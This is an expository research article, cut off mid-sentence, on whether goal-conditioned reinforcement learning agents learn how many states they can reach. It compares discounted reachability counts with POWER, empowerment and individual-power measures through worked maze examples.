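# Do agents trained to reach many goals learn how many states they can reach?

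## What would it mean for an agent to know how many states it can reach?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment. Most textbook cases give the agent a single task, such as winning a game or balancing a pole. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent learns to reach many goals. For example, a robot arm learns to bring a block to any spot on a table, or a simulated mouse learns to run to any square of a maze. The agent receives the current goal as an input along with what it senses. After training, it has an estimate of how well it can reach each goal from each position.

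An agent can reach more goals from a crossroads than from a pit. The agent learned about its goals one at a time, so it is unclear whether it also learned anything about how many it can reach from a given place.

### Values for one goal and for every goal

Suppose a maze has five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent can walk both ways between neighbouring squares, except at a ledge between 3 and 4, where it can drop from 3 to 4 but cannot climb back. Each square is a *state*, a description of the agent's situation complete enough to determine what can happen next. The *actions* are left and right. The *transitions* are the rules that give the next state for each state and action. Here they are certain, but in general they are probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state.

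The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and it defines the task. In this example, it is 1 when the agent reaches square 5, where the run ends, and 0 otherwise. A *discount* between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onward. The value of square 3 is 0.81 under the policy "always go right" and 0 under "always go left". States, actions, transitions, reward and discount make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field.

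Now let the goal vary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, needed a measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another, because they wanted to penalise agents that put states out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the value of the best policy when arrival at y pays 1 and nothing else pays:

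R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

Here γ is the discount, N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance. The same quantity has a step-by-step form. R(y; y) is 1, and from any other state R(x; y) is γ times the best average reachability that a single action can secure. In the five-square maze that means multiplying by 0.9 for every step back from the goal. The full set of values, rounded, is:

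| From | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Square 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Square 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Square 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

A *goal-conditioned value function* V(s,g) fills in such a table by scoring how well an agent in state s can reach goal g. The *reachable set* of s is the set of states with a score above zero, and the size of that set is the *reachability count* of s. The count is five for squares 1 to 3 and two for squares 4 and 5.

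The scores are harder to interpret in environments less tidy than this maze. Each score combines distance with chance, so 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of arriving in one step and otherwise never arrives. With the discount set to 1, distance no longer affects the score, and Krakovna and colleagues show that R becomes the highest probability of ever arriving. Their definition also uses the best of all possible policies, whereas a trained agent has only an estimate, usually tied to the policies it has learned. A learned score near zero can therefore mean either that no route exists or that the agent never found one.

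The scores also leave out direction. From square 2, goals 1 and 3 both score 0.9, though one is to the left and the other to the right. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) illustrates the general point with a fork in the road, where two equally distant goals have the same value but require opposite moves. An agent needs direction to choose its next move, but to count the states it can reach, it needs to know only whether it can get to each one and perhaps how soon.

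### What the goals have in common

The table's twenty-five entries are not independent, since a single ledge accounts for all six zeros. An agent that learned each entry separately would have to discover the ledge six times, but it could discover the ledge just once if it carried knowledge from one goal to the next. This is the basic reason to expect that training on many goals teaches an agent something about the environment in general. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for tasks in which the goal keeps changing, and reported good transfer of knowledge between goals.

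Foster and Dayan (2002) gave an early description of what the goals share in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*. They used three grid mazes of 96, 98 and 256 states, in which any state could be the goal. A move succeeded four times in five and was otherwise replaced by a random legal move. Each move that did not end at the goal carried a penalty of 1, so a state's value was roughly the expected number of steps to the goal, and lower values were better. When they compared the value functions for two goals, the values differed everywhere, but the sudden jumps were in the same places, along the walls.

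They then asked whether a statistical procedure could find the walls from the values alone, without a map or coordinates. Their model divides the maze into a fixed number of fragments. Each state's degree of membership in each fragment is the same for every goal, but each fragment has a typical value that changes with the goal. Fitting the model finds the memberships that best account for the value functions of many goals at once, so states end up in the same fragment when their values rise and fall together as the goal moves.

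In the two-room maze of 98 states, the values for two goals were enough to divide the maze sensibly into four fragments, provided that the two goals were not close together. For the four-room maze of 256 states, Foster and Dayan used a two-level version of the model. Its upper level identified the four rooms, and four goals gave nearly the same result as all 256. Across 50 simulation runs in the two-room maze, a learner given the two-goal fragments as extra input learned to reach the other 96 goals faster than the same learner given no fragments or random ones.

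So values for a handful of goals contain a good deal of the layout, but the study is weak evidence about counting. Walls in these mazes make journeys longer but never impossible, so every state can reach every other and the reachability count is the same everywhere. Only the number of states reachable within a limited number of steps could differ from place to place, and Foster and Dayan did not look for it. One of their checks is even evidence against counting. They repeated the analysis on a two-room maze with four times as many states and got essentially the same four fragments. That consistency is good in a description of layout, but it means the fragments don't contain the number of states. A separate procedure, rather than an agent, extracted the fragments from finished value functions, and the experimenters then supplied them to the agent.

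Later work moved the shared structure inside the learner. *Learning Shared Representations in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes learning value functions for 30 randomly chosen goals in a four-room environment from a common set of five features. The features split the environment into regions, and a new learner given only those five features and 200 samples could learn to reach any of the four rooms. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a single network that estimates V(s,g) for all states and goals, including goals not seen in training. In both cases, the goals mainly share the layout of the environment.

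There is an argument that the network should also learn something closer to a count of reachable states. In the table, the rows for squares 4 and 5 are mostly zeros, and the row for square 3 is high throughout. If a network has learned that most goals score badly from square 5, it can predict a low score for an unfamiliar goal there and usually be right. Knowing how good a state is for goals in general therefore reduces errors, which training favors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, interpret the work of Schaul and colleagues similarly. They write that the regularities such a network learns across value functions suggest that some states are valuable for many different reward functions. They call these states powerful, since they take power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they cite Foster and Dayan among those who had noticed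 that value functions carry this kind of information.

That reading is plausible, but it appears in one sentence of a survey of related work, and Turner and colleagues did not test it on a trained network. Their theorems concern optimal policies, and they leave learned policies to future work. The inference also has a gap, because a network could fully exploit a regularity across value functions, such as which states belong to the same room, without ranking any room above another. A network with enough capacity could also fit every state and goal pair closely, without needing a general estimate for each state.

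### Recoverable, encoded, used

Saying that an agent knows how many states it can reach could mean three things. The count might be *recoverable* from the learned values, so that anyone who queries them for every goal can work it out. It might be *encoded* in the network's internal features at a state, so that some simple function, called a read-out, can extract it. Or it might *guide choice*, so that the agent acts differently because the number is high or low.

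The number of states an agent can reach might be recoverable from its answers, stored in the agent, or used in its decisions. A clerk at a railway enquiry desk illustrates the difference. She can say how long the journey to any station takes, or that no train goes there. A visitor with a list of all the stations could ask about each one and count how many can be reached from hers, even if she has never counted them herself. Now suppose visitors ask for the count so often that she memorises it, and she knows that trains run to 140 stations from hers and to 12 from the terminus up the valley. She might still choose a flat by its rent. The number guides her choice only if she turns down the cheap flat in the valley because it has trains to so few stations. Her address alone would not prove this, since many people live near big stations for the shops.

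The line between recoverable and encoded is harder to draw for a network than for the clerk, because in a fixed maze the agent's position already determines the count. A powerful enough read-out could take the number of the square, account for the ledge and compute the count itself, even if the network had never done so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that an arbitrarily powerful read-out measures only how much information the features carry about a concept. Encoding depends on the format of that information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the eye in *Use and usability*. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that identity becomes explicit. Researchers commonly count information as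 explicit when a linear read-out, a weighted sum of the features, can recover it.

Even a linear read-out can return the correct reachability count from a representation that doesn't encode it. Suppose five switches represent the five squares, with exactly one switched on at a time. Weights of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 then give the correct count for every square, but the switches encode only which square the agent is in, and the counts come from the weights the experimenter supplied. A read-out is informative only if it also works on states, or preferably whole mazes, that were not used to fit it.

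A number can pass that test and still have no effect on what the agent does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from brains and machines. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task never required, and how accurately a property can be decoded is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether behaviour changes as expected.

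This test must separate the effect of the reachability count from that of the current goal's value. Blocking a corridor lowers both the count and the values of particular goals, so an agent that considers only its current goal will also change course. A cleaner test uses a fork where both branches lead to the goal in the same number of steps, but one drops over a ledge that the agent can't climb back up. The current goal then has the same value on both branches, and only the count differs. If the agent regularly avoids the ledge, and stops avoiding it when an experimenter alters only the encoded count, the count guides its choice.

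Ordinary goal-reaching training rewards both branches of such a fork equally, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer one. Baker and colleagues make a related point about a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls is useless to the rat until its task changes to climbing out. Similarly, the number of states beyond the ledge is useless to an agent whose run ends at its current goal, but it matters when the agent will next have to reach a goal it does not yet know.

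## How can the number of reachable states be computed from values for many goals?

In a deterministic world, where every action has one certain result, exact goal values give the number of reachable states directly. Chance plays no part in them, so each value is the discount γ raised to d(s,g), the fewest steps from state s to goal g:

V(s,g) = γ^d(s,g)

or 0 where no route exists. Each value therefore converts back into a distance. At a discount of 0.9, for example, a value of 0.59 means five steps.

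The earlier counts for the five-square maze included the square the agent stood on. From here on, the counts leave it out, since the agent does nothing to get there. Squares 1 to 3 now each have a count of four, and squares 4 and 5, below the ledge, each have a count of one.

### Counting with a threshold or a sum

One way to count is to set a limit of k steps. Because γ is below 1, γ^d is at least γ^k exactly when d is at most k. The count within k steps is therefore

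N_k(s) = the number of goals g, other than s, with V(s,g) ≥ γ^k

For two steps at a discount of 0.9, the threshold is 0.81. Two goals meet it from square 1, four from square 3 and one from square 5. A shortest route never visits the same state twice, so in a world of n states every reachable goal is at most n − 1 steps away. Setting k to n − 1 therefore counts every reachable goal.

The other way is to add the values up:

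D(s) = the sum of V(s,g) over all goals g other than s

This is the discounted reachability count, which is 3.42 for square 3 and 0.9 for square 5. As the discount tends to 1, the value of every reachable goal tends to 1 and the value of every unreachable goal stays at 0, so the sum tends to the plain count of reachable goals. At a discount of 0.99, the sum for square 3 is 3.94, and its plain count is 4.

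The sum is in fact an average of the threshold counts:

D(s) = (1 − γ) × the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^k × N_k(s)

A goal d steps away is counted in N_k for every k ≥ d. The weights (1 − γ)γ^k for those k add up to γ^d, which is the goal's value. So the discounted count is the average number of states the agent can reach within a random time limit, where time has a 1 − γ chance of running out before each step. At a discount of 0.9, the agent gets nine steps on average.

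Heitzig and Potham (2026) use a sum of this kind to measure power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they look for an objective that would make AI systems preserve the power of the people around them. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, and raise that probability to the power ζ. They then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. They require ζ to be above 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes ranks above a choice between two coin tosses, and they suggest 2. In a deterministic world with one goal per state and a person who always takes the shortest route, the discounted probability of reaching a state d steps away is γ^d, and squaring it gives (γ²)^d. Squaring therefore only makes the discount steeper, for example 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the measure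 is the logarithm of a discounted count of reachable states.

Heitzig and Potham include the state the person is already in, which keeps their measure from falling below zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the same measure but excludes goals that hold before anyone has acted.

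Learned values make both counts less reliable. The threshold count needs values precise enough to separate k steps from k + 1, and the difference between those values shrinks as k grows. At a discount of 0.9, the values for ten and eleven steps are 0.349 and 0.314, while those for fifty and fifty-one are 0.0052 and 0.0046. The sum doesn't need a threshold, but errors in the individual values add up. If a network overestimates every value by 0.001 in a world of 10,000 states, the count is ten states too high.

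Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose the agent's only available move takes it to one of two states with equal probability. Without discounting, each state has a value of 1/2, so the values sum to 1, but two goals have values above zero. Either number could reasonably be called a count of reachable states. They are equal only when the agent can reach each reachable state with certainty.

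### POWER and empowerment

A count of states treats a goal as a place to arrive at. Turner and colleagues use a wider notion, in which a goal is any reward function R, a list of how much reward each state pays for every step the agent spends there. They draw reward functions from some distribution, find the best value V*_R(s) that any policy can obtain from s under each one, and average:

POWER(s,γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

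Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by that total. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect before it learns what the rewards are.

The simplest distribution gives every state an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with only one possible future then gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can go straight to the best of n states and stay there gets an average reward of n/(n + 1). This is the mean of the highest of n draws, since the chance that all n fall below x is x^n.

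With a different distribution, POWER turns back into the discounted count. Let one state, picked at random from all n, pay 1 while every other state pays nothing, and let the agent stay wherever it likes. The best policy goes to the paying state and stays there. Working through the formula gives

POWER(s,γ) = (1 + D(s)/γ) / n

so POWER and the discounted count rank states identically. The measures separate once many states pay at the same time, because the agent must then give up some rewards to collect others.

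Empowerment does without rewards and measures, in bits, how much influence the agent's actions have on where it ends up. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it for a horizon of n steps as

E_n(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing n actions, of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the state at the end, and I is their mutual information, which is the uncertainty about S minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the maximum "potential empowerment" because it concerns what the agent could do, as opposed to the "effective empowerment" of a given policy.

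In a deterministic world, the actions determine the end state, so knowing them leaves no uncertainty about it. The uncertainty about S is greatest when all possible end states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. As Mohamed and Rezende point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), several action sequences often lead to the same state, so an agent that picks actions with equal probability ends up too often in the states with many routes to them and does not reach the maximum.

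Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 10 by 10 squares in which the agent can move in four directions or wait. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 possible end squares) in the most confined square to 5.52 bits (46 end squares) in the best one. Because the agent can wait, the squares it can occupy after exactly five steps are the same as those it can reach within five steps. An agent with exact goal values could therefore get the same empowerment values by adding one to the threshold count, for its own square, and taking the base-2 logarithm.

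Using goal values to count the reachable states takes 100 values per square, one for each goal. Direct enumeration has to try 5^5 = 3,125 five-step action sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by five. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) proposes trying only a sample of the sequences and counting the different end states when there are too many sequences to try them all but few states to reach.

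When there are too many states to use each one as a goal, a random sample of goals can be used instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows how many random reward functions are enough to estimate POWER, and the same standard inequality applies to random goals. With about 740 sampled goals, the average value is within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Multiplying this average by the number of states estimates the discounted count of reachable states. In a world with a million states, however, an error of 0.05 in the average becomes an error of 50,000 states in the count, so this method cannot distinguish a state with ten reachable neighbours from a state with three.

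All of these numbers also depend on what the experimenter lists as a state. In another example from Salge and colleagues, an agent can push a box around an open grid. If it perceives only its own position, every square has the same empowerment. If it also perceives the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. The agent's abilities are the same in both cases. Similarly, the number of states counted for a goal-reaching agent depends on whether its goals specify only the agent's position or also the box's.

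### A hub and a corridor

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. From the hub, the agent can step to any of three exits. Each exit is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it. From the start of the corridor, the agent has only one possible move at each step. It passes through nine states and ends in a tenth, which is also absorbing. The discount is 0.9, and the counts exclude the starting state.

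| Measure | Hub | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability count | 3 | 10 |
| Discounted reachability count | 2.7 | 5.86 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, at any horizon | log2(3), about 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

The discounted counts are 3 × 0.9 for the hub and 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^10 for the corridor. At the hub, the agent picks the exit with the highest of three rewards and collects that reward forever, so its POWER is 3/4 on average. In the corridor, the agent has no choices, so its POWER is 1/2, the lowest possible with these rewards. After any number of steps, the agent can be in three different states if it started at the hub but only one if it started in the corridor, so the logarithm of the number of states is log 3 for the hub and 0 for the corridor.

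So the corridor scores higher on reachability, even though the hub offers more choice. Each goal's value measures only how soon an agent pursuing that goal would reach it. The fourth state of the corridor has a value of 0.9^4 because an agent with that goal would arrive in four steps, but it would also arrive in four steps with any other goal, or with none. States therefore count as reachable even if the agent has no choice about passing through them. At the hub, the agent does have a choice, and going to one exit means giving up the other two.

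Turner gives a formula that makes the difference precise. Let n_t be the number of states the agent can be in after exactly t steps. Then, with independent rewards,

POWER(s,γ) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(t−1) × the expected highest of n_t draws

The formula holds if, at each step, all the states the agent might be in lead to the same next states, or all are absorbing. The hub and the corridor meet this condition. n_t is always 3 at the hub and always 1 in the corridor, because the corridor's ten states are spread over ten steps. POWER here depends on how many states are available at the same step, whereas the reachability count ignores time. In other worlds the formula gives only an upper limit, since the best state at one step may not lead to the best state at the next.

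Discounting more steeply does not fix the count. The ten-state corridor scores higher than the hub at every discount factor above about 0.67, and at 0.9 even a four-state corridor does. The exponent that Heitzig and Potham recommend doesn't fix it either. Without the starting state, their measure gives the hub 1.28 bits and the corridor 1.90. They interpret log2(k) as the power of someone who can choose between k goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one. But their formula also gives log2(10), before discounting, to someone who is carried past ten goals with no choice.

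If the agent can wait in any state, it can stop anywhere in the corridor, so after ten steps it could be in any of eleven states, including the start. The corridor's empowerment at that horizon is log2(11), or 3.46 bits, and its POWER tends to 11/12 as the discount tends to 1. Waiting adds only one reachable state for the hub, whose empowerment is 2 bits and whose POWER tends to 4/5. The corridor now scores higher on every measure because the agent can choose when to stop.

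The goal values V(s,g), however, are the same whether the corridor forces the agent along or lets it stop, because waiting never shortens a route and a run ends when the agent arrives. With a complete table of these values for every state and goal, we can tell which states are reachable, but to compute POWER or empowerment we also need to know whether the agent can stay in each state.

A stricter definition of reaching a goal would remove the corridor's advantage. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use first-outcome goals, which the agent attains only if it reaches the target before any other target. If every state is a target, the corridor's count falls to 1 and the hub's stays at 3, and the logarithms of these counts match the empowerment figures in the table. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present this as a device for analysis, not as a claim that people care about the order of outcomes. The definition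 is too strict for an ordinary maze with every square as a target, because only the neighbouring squares still count and the result is just N_1. It works better when there are few targets and the states between them are not targets.

POWER partly reflects choices that lie further ahead. Suppose the tenth state of the forced corridor is the hub, with its three exits. Turner shows that the POWER at the start of a forced delay of ℓ steps is a weighted sum of the average reward and the POWER of the state at the end, with weights 1 − γ^ℓ and γ^ℓ. At a discount of 0.9, the start of this corridor has a POWER of 0.59, a little above the minimum. At 0.99 it has 0.73, close to the hub's 3/4. The reachability count is 13 at both discounts, even though the agent has no choice to make until it reaches the tenth of those states.

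### When every state can reach every other

In a maze like Foster and Dayan's, where an agent can get from any square to any other, the undiscounted reachability count is n − 1 at every square. The agent could report it correctly without any information about where it is, and an experimenter searching for it inside the agent would be searching for a constant. The count can vary between states only if there is a horizon or some moves are irreversible.

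With a horizon, the count describes how central a state is. When the discount is close to 1, γ^d is approximately 1 − d(1 − γ), so that

D(s) ≈ (n − 1) − (1 − γ) × the total distance from s to all other states

The first term is the same for every state, so only the total distance affects the ranking. In the five-square maze without its ledge, the middle square has a discounted count of 3.42 at a discount of 0.9, and the end square has 3.10. At a discount of 0.99, the counts are 3.94 and 3.90. The middle square ranks higher because its total distance to the other squares is smaller, although an agent can reach four other squares from either one.

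Empowerment behaves similarly. Salge and colleagues report that, in the 10 by 10 maze, squares with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all other squares, even though empowerment depends only on the next few steps. The relationship fails when something important lies beyond the horizon, such as a box too far away for the agent to push in time. Lengthening the horizon solves that problem, but with 100 steps the agent can reach every square from every other. Empowerment is then log2(100), or 6.64 bits, throughout the maze, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one square over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

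POWER also flattens out, and Turner and colleagues prove how quickly. If rewards lie between b and c, and two states can each reach the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

The proof uses the fact that an agent in the worse state can step to the better one and then act as it would have there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward, which has a weight of 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring squares differ by at most 0.1 at a discount of 0.9 and by at most 0.01 at 0.99. States that are j such moves apart differ by at most j times as much. Turner shows that as γ approaches 1, POWER becomes equal in all states if every state can reach every other.

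This bound does not apply to irreversible moves. If the ledge is back between squares 3 and 4 and the agent can wait on any square, then as the discount tends to 1, POWER tends to 5/6 on squares 1 to 3, the expected maximum of five rewards, and to 2/3 on squares 4 and 5, the expected maximum of two. In this limit, stepping over the ledge lowers POWER by 1/6, while the difference in POWER between squares 1 and 2 tends to 0. Turner proves that in deterministic worlds, POWER at a discount of 1 falls only when the agent loses some way of spending its time in the long run that would have been the best one for some reward function.

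By the same reasoning, goal values can reveal irreversible moves. If the agent can step back from s′ to s, the value of every goal from s′ is at least γ times its value from s. At a discount of 0.9, such a move can therefore lower the discounted count, which this time includes the agent's own state, by at most 10%. Between squares 3 and 4, the count falls from 4.42 to 1.9. If the values are exact, any drop of more than 10% means the agent cannot undo the move in a single step.

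## Do the measures of optionality pick out the same states?

The measures can disagree in small examples such as the hub and the corridor, but they might still agree in most environments. If they did, it would hardly matter which one a network encoded. Two papers from late 2026 help settle whether they agree. Ji and colleagues prove what empowerment measures geometrically, and compare empowerment with how well an agent can pursue a reward it learns only later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how empowerment relates to reaching goals, and test how often different measures pick the same best state.

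### What an agent could do and what it does

Suppose a hiker on a mountain top can take any of eight trails down, each ending in a different village. If she picks a trail at random, an observer can tell which one she took from the village where she ends up, and her *effective empowerment* is 3 bits. If she takes the same trail every day, her effective empowerment is zero. Her *potential empowerment* is 3 bits either way, because it depends only on what she could do from the top.

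Ji and colleagues define effective and potential empowerment using skills, which are policies that each have a label, Z. The agent draws a label at the start and follows the matching policy, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping before each step. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and the state where the agent stops. Potential empowerment is the highest value this mutual information can take over all sets of skills and all ways of drawing from them.

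Their version differs from the n-step one in two ways. Skills can react to what happens, whereas most earlier calculations, as *Empowerment* notes, fixed the whole action sequence in advance. Skills also stop at random instead of after a fixed number of steps. Using a fixed number can give odd results. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose n-step empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it doesn't converge as n grows. They also describe two states with equal empowerment at every n, although one gives the agent more control. From that state, but not the other, the agent can choose what it passes through independently of where it goes next. POWER is higher for the state with more control when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

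POWER, too, can describe either the best possible agent or a real one. In another example from Turner and colleagues, a left branch leads to two end states, and half of the available actions lead to each. A right branch leads to three end states, but two of them each require one specific action among more actions than any agent could try. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly not find the two rare actions. If we average over the policies this agent would actually use, its POWER is 1/2 on the right and still 2/3 on the left. A count based on learned goal values likewise describes what this agent can do, which may be less than what the environment allows.

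### Empowerment as a radius

Each policy gives the agent a probability of stopping in each state. This list of probabilities is the policy's occupancy. All the occupancies possible from a state s form a set P(s). With finitely many states, P(s) is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners.

The distance that matters here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = the sum over states of p × log2(p/q)

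which is large when p gives a high probability to states that q makes unlikely. Ji and colleagues prove that

potential empowerment of s = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

The centre of the set of reachable occupancies is the distribution q that minimises the distance to the farthest occupancy in the set, and that minimum distance is the radius. When the agent samples its skills optimally, its average occupancy is the centre, and the occupancy of every skill it uses is exactly one radius away. The proof extends results from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which showed that skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of the polytope, so each is the best policy for some reward function.

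With a discount of 0.9, an agent at the hub has a 0.1 chance of stopping before it moves and a 0.9 chance of stopping at the exit it chose. The centre gives each of the three exits a probability of 0.3. Each skill triples the probability of one exit, so the radius is 0.9 × log2(3), or 1.43 bits. The forced corridor allows only one occupancy, so its radius is 0.

Ji and colleagues also express potential empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent starts again from s after every stop, until it stops in a particular target state. On average, it needs fewer attempts if it always uses one skill that suits the target than if it draws a new skill each time. Potential empowerment is the average logarithm of the factor by which the expected number of attempts falls, for the best set of skills. This suggests that doorways should have high empowerment, because an agent in a doorway has to commit to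 one side to get anywhere quickly.

They checked this in small grids. For each square, they drew hundreds of random reward functions and computed the best occupancy for each function, which gave them many of the polytope's corners. They then found the best probability distribution over those corners. Missing corners can only lower the result, so their figures are lower bounds.

In an open 5 by 5 room, the middle square has the highest potential empowerment. Two other grids are 8 by 8, and each is divided into two rooms by a wall with a door. The door is in the centre of one grid and in a corner of the other. At a discount of 0.5, the agent takes one step on average before it stops, and the best squares are at the door in the first grid but in the middle of each room in the second. At a discount of 0.95, the agent takes 19 steps on average, and the best squares are at the door in both grids.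 A longer horizon is therefore enough to move the best square in the second grid from the middle of a room to a corner.

In another grid, there is a key at the top of a hallway, and the agent cannot enter some squares without it. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway and gets potential empowerment as its reward. It fetches the key and then walks to the centre of the grid, so the best state depends on what the agent carries as well as where it stands. The agent can also put the key back, so every state can reach every other and the plain reachability count is the same everywhere. A discounted count would vary, because an agent without the key has to fetch it before entering the closed squares. Ji and colleagues did not compute a discounted count for any of these grids, so their results do not show whether it would pick the same squares as potential empowerment.

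### Preparing for an unknown reward

*Empowerment* proposes that an agent which keeps its empowerment high will be well placed for many different tasks. Ji and colleagues formalize this with an agent that waits in state s with a fixed set of skills, learns a randomly drawn reward function, and then uses the skill that does best under it. The adaptation score J(s) is the average reward the agent gets. The rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and, in the standard case, a variance equal to the number of states. If the agent has a skill for every corner of the polytope, J(s) is γ times POWER with these rewards, so comparing empowerment with adaptation means comparing empowerment with a form of POWER.

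They prove that J(s) is at least about 0.34 times the effective empowerment in bits. This bound holds for any set of skills, including the set that achieves potential empowerment, so in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some adaptation.

However, the guarantee is too loose to rank states by. When the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, the guaranteed score is 0.34 and the true score is 0.80. With sixteen such outcomes, the scores are 1.37 and about 7.1.

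The gap arises because adaptation depends on a different measure of size, the *Gaussian width*. The Gaussian width of a set of points is the largest inner product between any point in the set and a random vector, averaged over many vectors whose components are independent standard normal numbers. The points here are the occupancies of the skills, measured from their average and rescaled for the variance of the rewards. If a skill moves 0.1 of probability from one state to another, the expected reward changes by 0.1 times the difference between their rewards, however likely those states were before. The effect on KL divergence does depend on how likely they were, because KL divergence is calculated from ratios of probabilities.

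Ji and colleagues give an example where this changes the ranking. From one state, the agent can choose between two outcomes and always gets the one it chose. From a second state, it can aim for any of three outcomes, but it reaches the one it aimed for only 77% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. The first state has higher empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57 bits) but a lower adaptation score (0.80 versus 0.95).

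This reversal depends on the choice of reward variance. The example uses a reward variance of 2 for the two outcomes and 3 for the three. Ji and colleagues scale the variance this way because it leaves the distribution of returns unchanged when one state is split into several equivalent ones. But if both states belong to the same world and all rewards have a variance of 1, the adaptation scores are 0.564 for the two sure outcomes and 0.550 for the three blurred ones. The two sure outcomes then score higher on both measures. The counterexample works again, even with equal variances, if the agent hits its target 80% of the time. The three blurred outcomes then have 0.66 bits of empowerment and an adaptation score of 0.59, which is higher than the 0.56 of the two sure outcomes.

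The guarantee also fails in continuous spaces. Suppose an agent can go to any of 1,024 points within a millimetre of a given spot and stay there. At a discount of 0.9, its potential empowerment is at least 0.9 × log2(1,024), or 9 bits. But if rewards can change by at most 1 per metre, the choice of point changes the expected reward by at most 0.0018. With infinitely many points, empowerment can be infinite while the same limit on the benefit of choosing still holds. A count of reachable states has the same problem, since a finer grid adds states without making the agent any better prepared.

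Some distributions of reward functions make even widely separated choices worthless. Suppose an agent can enter any of 1,000 rooms, and all the rooms have the same reward under each reward function. That reward may vary greatly between functions, but the choice of room never matters. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and an adaptation score of zero.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares ways to measure human power and criticises both POWER and empowerment. It objects that POWER needs a distribution over rewards and confuses control with luck, because a state where rewards arrive whatever the agent does has high POWER. It objects to empowerment because a quantity unconnected to reward cannot show what people can still attain by their own standards. The objection about luck matters less when all states have the same average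 reward, because luck then adds the same amount to every state's POWER and cannot change the ranking. Luck still explains why a state with no choices has a POWER of 1/2 instead of zero.

### From goal values to individual power

*Individual power*, or I(s), is the name Heitzig and Potham give to their logarithm of summed goal probabilities, each raised to the power ζ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1, which the original axioms rule out. In a deterministic world where every other state is a goal and the person follows the best policy, the sum is then the discounted reachability count itself:

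I(s) = log2 of the sum over g of V(s,g) = log2 D(s)

The two measures therefore rank states identically. In the five-square maze with the ledge, the measure in bits is log2(3.42) = 1.77 on square 3 and log2(0.9) = −0.15 on square 5.

The discounted count also limits empowerment from above. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal, a fully rational person's individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as their empowerment. Their argument extends to many steps. Take each state's highest occupancy under any policy, add these up over all states to get a total Z, and divide each by Z to get a distribution q. No reachable occupancy is farther than log2(Z) from q, so by the radius theorem potential empowerment is at most log2(Z). An agent's occupancy of a state can't exceed its discounted probability of getting there, so Z is at most 1 + D(s), where the 1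 allows for the starting state. Hence

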